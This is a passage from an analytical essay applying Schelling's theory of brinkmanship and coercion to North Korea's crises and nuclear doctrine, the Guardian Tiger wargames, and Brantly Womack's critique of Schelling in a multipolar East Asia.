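Pollack concludes that North Korea has gone from a student of brinkmanship to a master of it. North Korea would lose a conventional war against the United States and South Korea, so it threatens to use nuclear weapons against their forces in the region. It also has missiles meant to reach American cities, which should make Washington hesitate to retaliate. Its warnings, especially before the yearly American exercises with South Korea, often suggest that events may slip out of control. After a crisis in August 2015, Kim boasted that peace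 had been reclaimed "from the brink of war on the edge of a cliff".

North Korea has kept building weapons for both purposes. *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (Garlauskas, Park and Imai, 2026) describes a small tactical warhead that North Korea says will fit at least eight delivery systems, and a much larger one that North Korea displayed beside an intercontinental missile.

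Pollack finds this alarming because he thinks that if some countries preserve the risk of nuclear war to protect themselves, someone will almost inevitably use a nuclear weapon eventually. If there were one crisis a year and each carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use over fifty years would be about 40 percent.

Brinkmanship in Schelling's sense requires a shared danger that pushes one side to give way, so frightening language alone is not enough. Some of North Korea's crises since 2010 fit this description better than others.

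### The shelling of Yeonpyeong

In March 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship, the *Cheonan*, and killed 46 sailors. Seoul blamed the North but did not retaliate. The North denied responsibility. On 23 November the North shelled Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island near the disputed sea boundary, and killed two servicemen and two civilians.

North Korea had sent a written warning that morning about a South Korean artillery drill near the island. According to Cho, the South largely dismissed it because the drill took place every year and the North routinely protested. In August the North had answered another exercise by firing 130 rounds into the sea.

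This time the North fired about 170 rounds at the island, and the South fired 80 back. South Korean President Lee Myung-bak's office first said he wanted to prevent escalation. It reworded the statement three times in under an hour, and the final version promised a firm response. South Korean jets armed to hit the North's guns took off but did not attack. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, later wrote that Seoul's original plans for retaliation had seemed "disproportionately aggressive", and that American leaders had spent days on the phone with their South Korean counterparts.

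In a poll a week later, 80 percent of South Koreans said the military should have responded more forcefully. On 20 December the South held another drill at Yeonpyeong. The North had threatened "deadly retaliations" but did nothing.

The South held back when the North raised the risk in November, but took the risk itself in December, and this time the North held back. The North gained no territory. Some analysts think Kim, who was about to succeed his father, wanted to prove himself as a commander.

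The attack was deliberate and brief, so it resembles Schelling's occasional booby trap more than his climbers on a slope. The danger came mainly from how South Korea might respond, and Washington worked hard to limit that danger.

### Mines and loudspeakers

On 4 August 2015 a landmine maimed two South Korean soldiers in the demilitarised zone. North Korea denied laying it. South Korea began broadcasting propaganda across the border through loudspeakers, and on 20 August the North fired four rounds towards them. By then Seoul had adopted a policy of replying disproportionately. It fired back between 29 and 36 artillery shells, according to The Diplomat's *Back From the Brink* (2015).

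The North declared a "semi-state of war" and threatened to shell the loudspeakers unless Seoul silenced them by 22 August, according to *Marathon talks bring the two Koreas back from the brink of conflict*. The North also doubled its artillery forces near the zone and sent out submarines. The South Korean president, Park Geun-hye, demanded an apology.

After days of talks, the North expressed regret over the soldiers' injuries without admitting it had laid the mine. In return, the South agreed to stop the broadcasts. Padden (2015) reports in *North, South Korea Reach Deal to Avert War* that South Korea's national security adviser presented the statement as the apology Seoul had demanded.

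This crisis fits Schelling's model quite well. The North made a specific demand with a deadline, and the danger grew while both sides waited. Both raised the risk and both gave way, with the South turning off its loudspeakers and the North expressing regret. Like the Soviet demand for border talks in 1969, the North's demand was easy to meet, so even a modest risk of war may have been persuasive.

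Kim credited his nuclear weapons with the outcome, but there are simpler explanations. Mark Tokola, of the Korea Economic Institute of America, thought laying the mine was probably a misjudgement by the North Korean army. He argued that the North had no next step when Seoul refused to back down. Other analysts doubted that the North ever meant to attack, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Brinksmanship to Bargain*.

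South Korea also kept some leverage, because it could turn the loudspeakers on again. It did so in January 2016, after the North tested another nuclear weapon.

### Fire and fury

In 2017 North Korea tested intercontinental missiles and what it called a thermonuclear weapon. Donald Trump threatened it with "fire and fury", and Kim promised the "highest level of hardline countermeasure in history". In an October poll that Cho cites, 84 percent of Americans thought Trump was willing to use force against North Korea. There was also much talk in Washington of a limited "bloody nose" strike. Van Jackson, in *What Should Be Done?*, argues that the world came closer to nuclear war than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

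Kim Jong Un and Donald Trump both raised the risk of war in 2017, so brinkmanship is not used only by weaker states. Much of the danger lay in what an angry or humiliated leader might choose to do, which fits Pauly and McDermott's version of the theory better than Schelling's emphasis on chance events that leaders don't control.

It is hard to say who yielded. Kim met Trump in Singapore in June 2018 and paused his long-range missile tests, while Trump suspended some military exercises. Their talks broke down in Hanoi the next year.

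Kim kept his weapons through the crisis and became the first North Korean leader to obtain a meeting with a sitting American president. The United States got a pause in testing but no disarmament. Kim's threats may have helped prevent an American attack, but only if Trump had seriously intended one.

### Who would launch if Kim were dead?

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law that gives Kim sole command of its nuclear weapons. But if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) explains that this clause is meant to deter a strike on the leadership by showing that such a strike would not disarm the country.

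In Schelling's terms, a plan for nuclear war that can proceed without Kim is a delegated commitment. Kim might hesitate to start a nuclear war while he still hoped to survive, but the plan does not depend on his decision. Khrushchev made a similar threat when he said his rockets would fly automatically. North Korea published its threat, unlike the Soviets in *Dr. Strangelove*, who kept their doomsday machine secret.

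Specialists disagree about how much choice anyone below Kim would have. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by 38 North, an American website on North Korea, suggests that commanders would receive an order Kim had prepared earlier. Letting them decide would require more trust than Kim has shown in his generals, whom he replaces unusually often. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, the South Korean defence analyst Lee Sangkyu also cautions against calling the clause delegation, and compares it to Perimeter, a Russian system for sending launch orders after an attack on the leadership.

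North Korea's revised constitution, which Seoul released in May 2026, adds that Kim "may" delegate authority to use nuclear weapons to the nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats this as a new step towards decentralised control. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the change probably just makes existing plans public.

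The published article of the constitution only permits delegation, and the promise of an automatic strike comes from the 2022 law. Some news reports went further. *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) passed on a claim that the constitution now requires retaliation if someone assassinates Kim. The report appeared a few months after an Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

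A delegated commitment is only as reliable as the person who has to carry it out. A general who receives the order after Kim's death may prefer to disobey and survive. If Kim suspects this, or doubts that the order would get through, he has a reason to use his weapons early, while he can still give the order himself.

### Two plans to strike first

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so it plans to use precise conventional ones. Under a plan called Kill Chain, it would destroy North Korean missiles before they could be launched. Under another, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, it would attack the North's leaders and main military facilities. It also has missile defences.

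Kim cited Kill Chain when he announced the 2022 law, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*. The law allows him to use nuclear weapons if he judges that an attack on the leadership or on important strategic targets is coming. Each side therefore plans to strike first if it thinks the other is about to attack.

Schelling's surprise-attack problem shows why this is dangerous. Suppose Seoul counts a North Korean nuclear attack as a loss of 100 and expects striking first to reduce the loss to 30. By the rule given earlier, Seoul does better to strike once it thinks an attack is more than 30 percent likely. Suppose Kim would lose 100 if the South struck first but only 60 if he did, because he could destroy some of the air bases and missiles the South would use against him. He does better to strike once he thinks a Southern attack is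 more than 60 percent likely.

Suppose that in a crisis Kim moves his missile launchers out of their shelters only to protect them. He would also move them before launching an attack, so Seoul raises its estimate of the chance of an attack from 20 percent to 35 percent and prepares to strike. Kim sees those preparations and thinks an attack on him is 70 percent likely, so both governments now have a reason to fire.

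The automatic clause could make such a crisis safer if Seoul believed it. If killing Kim would not stop a nuclear strike, the South's loss from attacking first might be 70 instead of 30, and its threshold for doing so would rise to 70 percent. Truck movements alone would then give it no reason to attack.

But the South might instead try to destroy the launchers, leaders and communications all at once, which would require acting early. The clause also makes a breakdown in communications more dangerous, because an officer who has lost contact with Pyongyang may not know whether Kim is dead or a cable has failed. Allied forces could also hit nuclear weapons by accident, because, as Garlauskas and his co-authors point out, many North Korean missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Talmadge described the same danger in a war over Taiwan.

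### The American guarantee

The American troops in South Korea are a tripwire, but unlike the few hundred who remained there in 1950, they have a defence treaty and a strong South Korean army behind them. They also give the North a target. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in May 2026 Kim ordered more long-range artillery near the border, aimed at Seoul and the American headquarters.

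The troops also expose Washington to the consequences of decisions made in Seoul. If South Korea had bombed the North's guns in 2010, Americans could have died in the war that followed. That helps explain why Gates and his colleagues spent so long on the phone.

In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, Joe Biden and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tried to make the American nuclear guarantee more convincing. They created a group for the two governments to discuss nuclear planning, though the American president still decides whether to use American nuclear weapons. Washington also promised more visible visits by its nuclear forces, and South Korea reaffirmed its promise not to build nuclear weapons.

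The allies have also threatened to end Kim's regime if it launches any nuclear attack. This should help to deter a first attack, but it gives the regime little reason to stop after one, because it would then expect to be destroyed whether or not it used another weapon. The threat would no longer include any assurance that the regime would survive if it held back.

Garlauskas and his co-authors add that the threat may not be credible against a small attack, and that it could unite the North Korean elite behind Kim. They suggest warning the people who might carry out an attack that the allies would hold them personally responsible. The warning would exploit the weakness in Kim's delegated commitment by giving his officers a reason to disobey.

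### Should South Korea build its own bomb?

Many South Koreans doubt that an American president would risk an American city to save Seoul, much as de Gaulle doubted that Kennedy would risk one to save Paris. Polls have repeatedly found majorities in favour of a South Korean bomb, and Yoon raised the possibility in January 2023. Supporters argue that a threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own country is easier to believe than a promise from an ally. A South Korean bomb would also protect the country if Washington withdrew its guarantee.

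Opponents of South Korea building its own nuclear weapons warn that it would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would risk sanctions and damage to its alliance with the United States. Japan might follow its example. Some South Koreans would prefer the United States to bring back the tactical nuclear weapons it removed in 1991. This would strengthen the American guarantee without breaking the treaty, but it would also give the North more targets to strike early.

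The case for a South Korean bomb is stronger on credibility than on crisis stability. A new arsenal would be small and probably vulnerable at first, so the North would have a reason to destroy it before it grew. South Korea might eventually hide its weapons well enough to remove that reason, perhaps on submarines, but the danger would remain until then.

Garlauskas and his co-authors found in interviews and meetings that most South Korean officials and experts wanted rapid American nuclear retaliation above all. They were much less interested in preparing their own conventional forces to fight alongside American nuclear forces. Plans and consultative groups may therefore reassure them less than Washington hopes.

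### The Guardian Tiger exercises

The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, has run three exercises called Guardian Tiger to study limited nuclear attacks in East Asia. A Pentagon agency sponsored them. *A rising nuclear double-threat in East Asia* (Garlauskas, Gilbert and Imai, 2025) describes the first two, which were set in 2030 and involved more than sixty officials, officers and outside experts. Separate teams played the United States, its allies, China and North Korea.

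The first exercise began with North Korean attacks on South Korean ships, aircraft and island bases. The North then used chemical weapons and, after Chinese forces entered its territory, fired a small nuclear weapon at a South Korean destroyer. The American players could not agree on a response. Their proposals ranged from conventional strikes to a nuclear strike near Pyongyang.

In another version of the exercise, North Korea announced that it had delegated authority to use tactical nuclear weapons. The team playing its leaders had kept the decision for Kim and made the announcement mostly for effect, but the Americans could not tell. They sent messages to the phones of the North Korean elite, warning that anyone involved in a nuclear attack would be held responsible. The regime shut down the phone network and later hit a naval base with a nuclear missile. The allies replied with a large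 conventional strike and then negotiated.

The second exercise began with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. North Korea used the crisis to press for the removal of American troops from the South, and eventually hit a South Korean air base with a small nuclear weapon. The allies set out to overthrow Kim, but the exercise director thought their ground offensive would probably stall before it reached Pyongyang. The organisers concluded that the United States might be unable to fight either China or North Korea without the other joining in.

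The third exercise, published in September 2026, had more than a hundred participants from seven countries. It was set in 2032, during a war that North Korea did not appear to be winning.

| Turn | North Korean nuclear attack | Allied response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An underwater explosion sinks a South Korean warship | Conventional strikes destroy the Kim family's villas at Wonsan |
| 2 | A thermonuclear weapon explodes above the island of Dokdo | More conventional strikes; nuclear-capable aircraft move to Kunsan air base |
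| 3 | A very small weapon puts Osan air base out of action | Limited conventional and nuclear strikes, with an ultimatum |
| 4 | Several tactical weapons destroy the aircraft at Kunsan | Conventional and nuclear strikes to end the regime |

The last allied strikes led to combat with Chinese forces and set off the North's pre-planned nuclear retaliation, which ended the exercise.

The most revealing misunderstanding was over the allies' attack on the villas. The allies chose conventional weapons and made clear that they were not trying to kill Kim. The North Korean team thought the attack far more escalatory than the allies intended, and also took it as a sign that the allies feared nuclear war. That team would have seen a nuclear strike on a North Korean ship or port as less escalatory and more resolute. Schelling's idea of using nuclear weapons to bargain depends on both sides understanding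 such messages, and here they disagreed even about which weapons were more escalatory.

The players also spent so much time deciding how to answer the last explosion that they hardly prepared for the next one. Garlauskas and his co-authors recommend training forces and the public to keep going after a limited nuclear attack, so that Pyongyang would expect to gain less from one. This is deterrence by denial, and it makes sense unless Pyongyang takes the preparations as a sign that the allies are more willing to start a nuclear war.

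We cannot estimate from the exercises how likely such an attack is. By design, the third one gave North Korea plausible conditions for a nuclear attack in every turn, and American specialists played its leaders. The disagreements were not written into the scenario, so they are more informative than the number of explosions.

### Is Pyongyang mainly trying to deter an invasion?

North Korea may only want to stop the United States and South Korea from overthrowing its government. Its 2022 law names deterrence as the main purpose of its nuclear weapons. Much of its apparent aggression also responds to allied actions. For example, the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Conducts Nuclear Strike Drill* describes missile drills that followed North Korean criticism of an American exercise. On this view, threats of nuclear war are mostly routine, and it was reasonable for the South to dismiss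 the warning of November 2010, even though that judgement turned out to be wrong.

The formula for the greatest risk a government will accept supports part of this reading. Suppose Kim counts nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. If defeat in an invasion would end his rule and probably his life, he might count it as a loss of 800 and accept up to an 80 percent risk of nuclear war to avoid it. If he counts giving way over loudspeakers as a loss of 2, he would accept a risk of only 0.2 percent. His nuclear threats are therefore much more credible as a response to invasion than as a way to win small disputes.

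Still, the law also allows nuclear use to seize the initiative in a war, not only as a last resort. According to NK Pro's *Full text* (2022), the law greatly expanded the conditions for nuclear use set out in the 2013 law. Snyder's paradox also suggests that if Kim feels safe from invasion, he may think he can shell another island without much danger.

Pollack is right that North Korea's nuclear doctrine resembles Schelling's theory, but the country's behaviour in crises resembles the theory less. The attacks of 2010 were sudden and limited, and the North stepped back when the South repeated its drill. The North used a growing danger to win something specific only in 2015, and it had to offer something in return.

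### Kim's position in late 2026

In November 2026 Kim ignored Trump's offer to meet during a visit to Asia. Days later Kim toured plants that make nuclear material and called for more weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *North Korea's Kim calls for wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons* reports that he also wanted to deploy tactical nuclear weapons more widely. Spreading them out would make them harder to destroy but harder for one man to control. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*, found satellite evidence of a large new facility beside the country's main reactor.

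Kim may not have ruled out talks. Panda (2026), in *What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance*, thinks Kim may have been showing Washington what kind of arms control he would discuss.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has tried to lower the risk by removing the loudspeakers and withdrawing troops from some guard posts. Kim has continued to fortify the border. But North Korea's new constitution contains no hostile language about the South, and Lee Jung-chul, a specialist at Seoul National University, thinks this could help the two countries coexist, according to News First's *North Korea Grants Kim Command Over Nuclear Forces* (2026).

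Kim also has Russian support. He signed a mutual defence treaty with Moscow in 2024 and sent troops to fight against Ukraine. With Russia as well as China behind him, he has less to fear from sanctions and less need to accept an American invitation. The designers of the third Guardian Tiger exercise assumed that Russian technology would keep improving his missiles, but in the exercise Russia withdrew its air defences from North Korea as the fighting grew worse. Kim has as much reason as de Gaulle had to wonder whether an ally would risk nuclear war for him, and so to keep his own weapons.

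## Does a theory made for two superpowers still fit East Asia?

Schelling wrote during a contest between two superpowers, each with its own camp of allies. Kim Jong Un now has to consider what Washington, Seoul, Beijing and Moscow will each do, and the governments in East Asia's other disputes must also watch several neighbours. In *Contra Schelling* (2025), the American political scientist Brantly Womack admires Schelling's reasoning but argues that *Arms and Influence* rests on three premises that seemed obvious in the 1960s and no longer hold.

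### Three premises from the 1960s

One premise of Schelling's theory is that strategy means bargaining against an adversary, with each side trying to gain by limiting what the other can do. Womack objects that governments will meet again over issues nobody can foresee. A government that wins today's quarrel by threats may need its victim's help next year, and other governments will remember how it behaved.

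Schelling also assumed that security outranks other concerns and that a government can deal with it separately from them. This was reasonable when countries traded mostly within their own Cold War camp. Now a country that makes a military threat can lose customers and suppliers.

The last premise is that the United States dominates its own camp and can keep order there by punishing disobedience. Womack points out that Schelling compared the removal of Iran's prime minister in 1953 to disciplining a child. Womack calls credibility earned this way "command credibility". He prefers "leadership credibility", which a state earns by serving other countries' interests as well as its own and respecting their independence.

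Womack calls today's world "multinodal", meaning that states are points in a web of relationships that no single power controls. The United States and China are the largest, but it is hard to rank one above the other. China's economy passed 120 percent of America's in 2023 when measured by purchasing power, but he expects it to reach only 80 percent by 2037 at market exchange rates. He compares coercion to gunpowder, which needs compression as well as explosive force, because a threat works poorly if the target can turn to other partners.

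### Vietnam, Singapore and Ukraine

Smaller states often hedge, which means staying on good terms with rival powers so that no single relationship becomes indispensable. Vietnam has "comprehensive strategic partnerships", its highest level of diplomatic ties, with China, Russia, the United States, India, Japan and Australia. When its leaders visit Washington, they also visit Beijing. Womack thinks each partnership strengthens Vietnam's bargaining position in the others.

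Singapore hedges and arms at the same time. It has two years of compulsory military service, and in 2023 only Israel and the United States spent more on defence per person. It also builds ties with its neighbours. In January 2025 it and Malaysia announced a special economic zone five times the size of Singapore, which gives Singapore some of the hinterland it lost when Malaysia expelled it.

But Womack's main case is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He argues that it would have been a mistake even if Kyiv had fallen in days. Ukrainians would have resisted the occupation, other former Soviet states would have pulled away, Finland and Sweden would have joined NATO anyway, and Russia would have become more dependent on China.

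Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an awkward case to use against Schelling, because much of it was brute force. Russia tried to seize the capital and replace the government, and Biddle treats an army's removal of a government as brute force. Womack replies that Moscow's aim was still to make Ukraine behave as it wished. But a state that installs a new government no longer needs the old one's consent. Schelling's account of nuclear risk also fits NATO countries' decision to arm Ukraine but not send their armies to fight a nuclear power.

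Applying the argument to East Asia therefore takes some work. China does have a great deal to lose there. Womack's earlier book, *Recentering Pacific Asia* (2023), describes the region's economy as larger than those of the United States and the European Union combined, and argues that China's role in the world will depend mainly on how well the region holds together. China also exports more than twice as much to the rest of the region as to the United States.

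However, most Chinese coercion comes in small steps. A water cannon at Scarborough Shoal does not frighten Indonesia the way the invasion of Ukraine frightened Finland. Finland could also join an existing alliance of more than two dozen countries, while Southeast Asia has no comparable alliance. So the backlash Womack predicts should be weaker in East Asia, at least until China does something much more violent.

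### What Schelling's defenders can reply

Schelling anticipated the objection that his theory fits only two powers, and in the preface to *Arms and Influence* he called his analysis "probably just as valid in a world of several competing powers". He did not prove this, but his basic reasoning never depended on two camps. A state facing a threat compares what it would lose by complying with what it would lose by refusing, however many allies it has.

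Hedging also fits the earlier inequality, in which a target complies when *c* < (*p* − *q*) × *h*. Suppose a neighbour would lose 20 by complying with a Chinese demand and 50 from a trade embargo. It expects a 90 percent chance of an embargo if it refuses and a 10 percent chance if it complies. The right-hand side is then (0.9 − 0.1) × 50 = 40, so it complies. If its other partners can replace 60 percent of the lost trade, it loses only 20 from the embargo, the right-hand side falls to 16, and it refuses. Womack would say the country refused because it had hedged, while Schelling would say the threatened harm was too small.

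Womack could answer that a theory of coercion is not much use if coercion seldom works. But Schelling never said it was easy, and Biddle writes that much of his purpose was to explain how complex it is, even for a state with most of the advantages. She adds that small states can coerce too, since determination usually matters more than power. North Vietnam eventually coerced the United States by making victory require too great a sacrifice. This counts against Womack's claim that Schelling's approach presumes the stronger side will prevail, although Schelling badly underestimated North Vietnam.

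Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, offers another explanation for why strong states' threats fail. American threats have worked only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the study. Pauly thinks the neglected cause is a lack of assurance, which Schelling treated as half of any threat. U.S. officials have been slower to recognize its importance. U.S. national security strategies published since 1987 contain, on average, 13 times as many threats as assurances.

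Pauly also found 21 attempts to stop a country's nuclear weapons programme by threatening sanctions or force, and 15 of them (71 percent) won some concession. He counts partial and temporary concessions, so this rate is not comparable with Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures, which use a much stricter standard for success. The rate still suggests that states with other partners cannot always escape pressure.

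The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is an example, because several governments were applying the pressure. In his last chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly explains that Iran accepted limits after Washington had separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy. Legislation had also limited Congress's power to block sanctions relief, and Israel had decided not to attack on its own. The assurance lasted only three years, until Donald Trump reimposed the sanctions in 2018.

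Pauly's defence answers only part of Womack's complaint. In the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly distinguishes assurance from reassurance, which makes states see each other as less threatening in general. Womack wants powerful states to offer something closer to reassurance. An assurance might fully convince the Philippine government that China would put away its water cannon if Philippine boats left Scarborough, but the government might still resent being told to leave.

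Trade has not ended coercion in Asia either. Writing early in Trump's first term, Robert Ayson and Manjeet Pardesi observed that no major power had fought even a limited war between states in East Asia since China's brief war with Vietnam in 1979, but found that actions between peace and large-scale combat had become ubiquitous. Schelling's account of threats covers this kind of contest, so the region's long peace does not show that his subject has disappeared.

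### What changes with more players?

A more modest position is to keep Schelling's account of risk and add what his simplest models leave out, above all other governments. A government that wants a bargain may be unable to stop another from wrecking it. In 1757 a British garrison in North America surrendered to a French general, who let it march away. France's Native allies, who had come a long way for plunder and had not accepted those terms, attacked the retreating column. Pauly uses the episode to show how a coercer can lose control of its own coalition.

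An extra coercer can make a target less likely to give in, even though it adds to the danger. Suppose complying would do a government 20 units of harm and being attacked would do it 100. The government expects a 60 percent chance of attack if it refuses and a 10 percent chance if it complies. Now add a second power with a 70 percent chance of attacking whatever the government does. Assume two attacks would do no more harm than one.

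| | One coercer | Two coercers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack after refusing | 60% | 88% |
| Chance of attack after complying | 10% | 73% |
| Loss avoided by complying | 50 | 15 |
| Does the target comply at a cost of 20? | Yes | No |

North Korea faces this problem even when it deals only with the United States, because it has to deal with a president, a Congress and several departments. In 2017 Trump described the United States as "locked and loaded", while two members of his cabinet wrote that they had no interest in overthrowing Kim's government. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, a North Korean official could not understand how they could contradict the president so clearly.

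More players may also make some promises easier to believe. Pauly suggests that assurance may be hardest when one power dominates the world, because nobody can punish it for breaking its word. If so, China's rise could make American promises to third countries slightly more credible, a benefit Womack does not consider.

Schelling's simple models also assume that a target either accepts or refuses a demand. In *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion*, Echevarria (2021) regards this as a limitation. A target can also hedge. Japan, for example, has advised its fishermen to stay away from the Senkakus but kept its coast guard there, so it has neither accepted China's demand nor wholly refused it. Altman, writing on the fait accompli, adds that a challenger may act without waiting for an answer.

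Echevarria also warns that a tacit agreement may never have existed. China and the Philippines mostly keep their navies out of fights over reefs, but they may do so because both regard it as a rule or because each finds it convenient for now. The Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, has a broad meaning, which makes such misunderstandings more likely. Schelling did write about misperception, including false alarms and nervous burglars, but his models usually assume that both sides know which game they are playing.

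### Does coercion cost more partners than it gains?

Womack expects a coercer to lose more from other states' reactions than it gains from its target, and the events of mid-2026 give him some support. Chong (2026), in *Compellence and East Asia's Quiet Stumble Toward Crisis and Disorder*, reports that when Japan and the Philippines announced the boundary talks that angered China, they also agreed to share intelligence. Taipei praised both and offered to work with them, though it soon asked them to respect Taiwan's rights too. Chong argues that Chinese pressure is pushing such governments into partnerships and military build-ups.

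Governments that China has mostly left alone have reacted much less. Chong complains that governments in the region are reluctant to condemn compellence, and regards their silence as tacit acceptance. If Chong is right, China faces fairly few consequences for coercion.

Opinion surveys also support this. A Singapore institute questioned 2,008 people across Southeast Asia in January and February 2026, according to Thairath's *Survey Shows ASEAN Slightly Leans Toward China Over the US* (2026). If ASEAN, the regional association, had to choose between the two powers, 52 percent would prefer China and 48 percent the United States. The Nation Thailand's *ASEAN survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner* reports that the Philippines, Vietnam and Myanmar leaned towards Washington, while support for China was strongest in countries such as Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia has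 its own dispute with China in the Spratlys, so a territorial dispute is evidently not enough to turn people against Beijing.

The United States may be the better example of Womack's argument. CFR's *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026) reports that more than half of those surveyed named American leadership as their biggest geopolitical concern. China's aggressive behaviour had previously ranked first. Washington has relied heavily on tariffs and sanctions, which Womack warned would alienate the countries it wanted to lead. The survey is only a rough guide, since it forced people to choose between the United States and China, which their governments try hard to avoid doing.

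Whether coercion leaves a state better off depends on how many onlookers react with the backlash Zhang describes and how many become more cautious. Suppose China gains 10 by taking control of a reef, loses 4 for each neighbour that moves closer to the United States, and gains 2 for each one that becomes more careful not to offend China. If three neighbours move closer to the United States and the rest do nothing, China has a net loss of 2. If four others also become more careful, it has a net gain of 6.

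Womack's case would be much stronger if Indonesia or Malaysia responded to the pressure on Manila by offering bases or joining patrols, and China then eased off. Schelling's view of reputation would have more support if those governments began to concede sooner in their own disputes with China. So far, less has happened than Womack's argument predicts. The countries under the most pressure have moved closer together, but most of the others have kept hedging, and China has not eased off.

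### Do economic ties restrain or supply weapons?

Closer economic ties with its neighbours may not make China less coercive, even if coercion would cost it trade. *Multilateral Constraints on Chinese Behavior in South China Sea Territorial Disputes* (McDade, 2020) argues that trade and membership of international bodies restrain China only when it is accountable to those bodies, meaning that they influence its policy.

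| Period | China's relative power | Accountability | Territory China gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–95 | High | Low | Part of the Paracels; Johnson South and Mischief reefs |
| 1995–2001 | Low | High | None |
| 2001–09 | High | High | None |
| Since 2009 | High | Low | Scarborough Shoal |

The period from 2001 to 2009 is the most useful for McDade's argument, since China was strong and still took nothing. Zhang also found that China refrained from coercion during part of this period. But McDade partly judges accountability by whether a dispute's resolution changed China's behaviour, and then uses accountability to explain that behaviour, which is close to circular. He also describes China as powerful in the early 1990s, when Zhang calls it weak, though they seem to be comparing it with different opponents.

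World Politics Review's *The Changing Nature of Coercive Power* explains that when members of a dense network can reach each other only through a central member, that member can use their dependence against them. China occupies something like this position in Asian manufacturing. Inside Story describes a regional production system that markets rather than governments built around China. Beijing used that position when it restricted rare earth exports to Japan in its quarrel with Sanae Takaichi.

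The restrictions did not make Takaichi retract her remarks about Taiwan. Schelling's defenders would expect China to use economic ties to pressure Japan, as it did, but Womack would expect that pressure to fail. If Japan finds other suppliers, China's next embargo will hurt it less, and Womack will have been right that states respond to sanctions by depending less on the country that imposes them.

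Which countries China pressures, and how hard, could provide further evidence. If trade restrains China, it should treat its most valuable trading partners most gently, even when they defy it. If trade mainly gives China ways to coerce others, it should press hardest on the countries that can least easily replace Chinese trade. The 2012 embargo on Philippine bananas fits the second pattern.

### Do smaller states set the pace?

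Womack thinks smaller states now have much more freedom to act, and Brookings' *Indo-Pacific perspectives on the prospect of a US-China G2* describes them as strategic agents rather than bystanders. Several recent crises fit this view. The Philippines and Japan began the boundary talks that preceded China's patrols east of Taiwan, and a single answer Takaichi gave in parliament set off a year of Chinese economic pressure. In 2024 the Philippines turned down American help at Second Thomas Shoal and made its own arrangement with China.

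Allies already had some of this freedom during the Cold War. Chiang Kai-shek refused to leave Quemoy when Eisenhower asked him to, and de Gaulle built his own bomb. Womack's third premise describes the Cold War poorly because American control over allies was looser in the 1950s and 1960s than the premise implies. Schelling's theory therefore had to account for independent allies from the beginning.

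Hedging can also protect a country's independence without protecting its territory. Vietnam's many partnerships help it avoid taking sides, but they did not prevent China from building an island at Antelope Reef.

Small states may find it easier to start a crisis than to control how it ends. In 2010, American officials spent days urging South Korea to show restraint after North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong. Southeast Asian governments still fear that the United States and China will decide matters without them. Before Trump met Xi in Beijing, the Lowy Institute reported that these governments worried about both a breakdown in US-China relations and a deal at their expense.

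The best test would be a crisis in which Washington and an ally want different things. If Manila kept sending boats to a shoal after Washington had asked it to stop, and China changed its plans to suit Manila, Womack could fairly claim that the smaller state had determined the course of the crisis. If the United States and China instead agreed on terms that Manila had to accept, the older picture of two superpowers managing their clients would look more accurate.

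### When does a two-player model mislead?

Several of the calculations in earlier sections treat a dispute as a contest between two governments. This works reasonably well when two captains are each trying to make the other turn away, but less well for Washington's position in the region. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the United States has spent 75 years deterring both sides in the Taiwan dispute, and pursues the same aim in the disputes over islands. An American promise that makes China more cautious may make Taiwan or the Philippines less cautious, an effect that a model with only China and the United States cannot capture.

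The Cold War camps also agreed on most of their boundaries. An Asia Times article points out that East Asia has no such consensus, and that China has maritime disputes with two American treaty allies as well as with Taiwan. Schelling's method relies heavily on lines that both sides recognise, but in East Asia a line that reassures one neighbour may look like an encroachment to another.

A two-player model can be badly wrong about East Asia. The immediate cause of China's patrols in June 2026 was an agreement between Japan and the Philippines. An analyst who studied only Beijing and Taipei would have looked for something Taiwan had done to provoke the patrols, and might have advised Taiwan to make a concession that would have had no effect.

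Researchers could check how common this is by comparing the timing of events in different places. If Chinese pressure on Taiwan usually follows Taiwan's actions, and pressure at Scarborough follows Philippine actions, separate two-player models will be good enough for most purposes. If pressure in one place regularly follows events in another, the models need more players, and a government could provoke a crisis for a neighbour it did not mean to involve.
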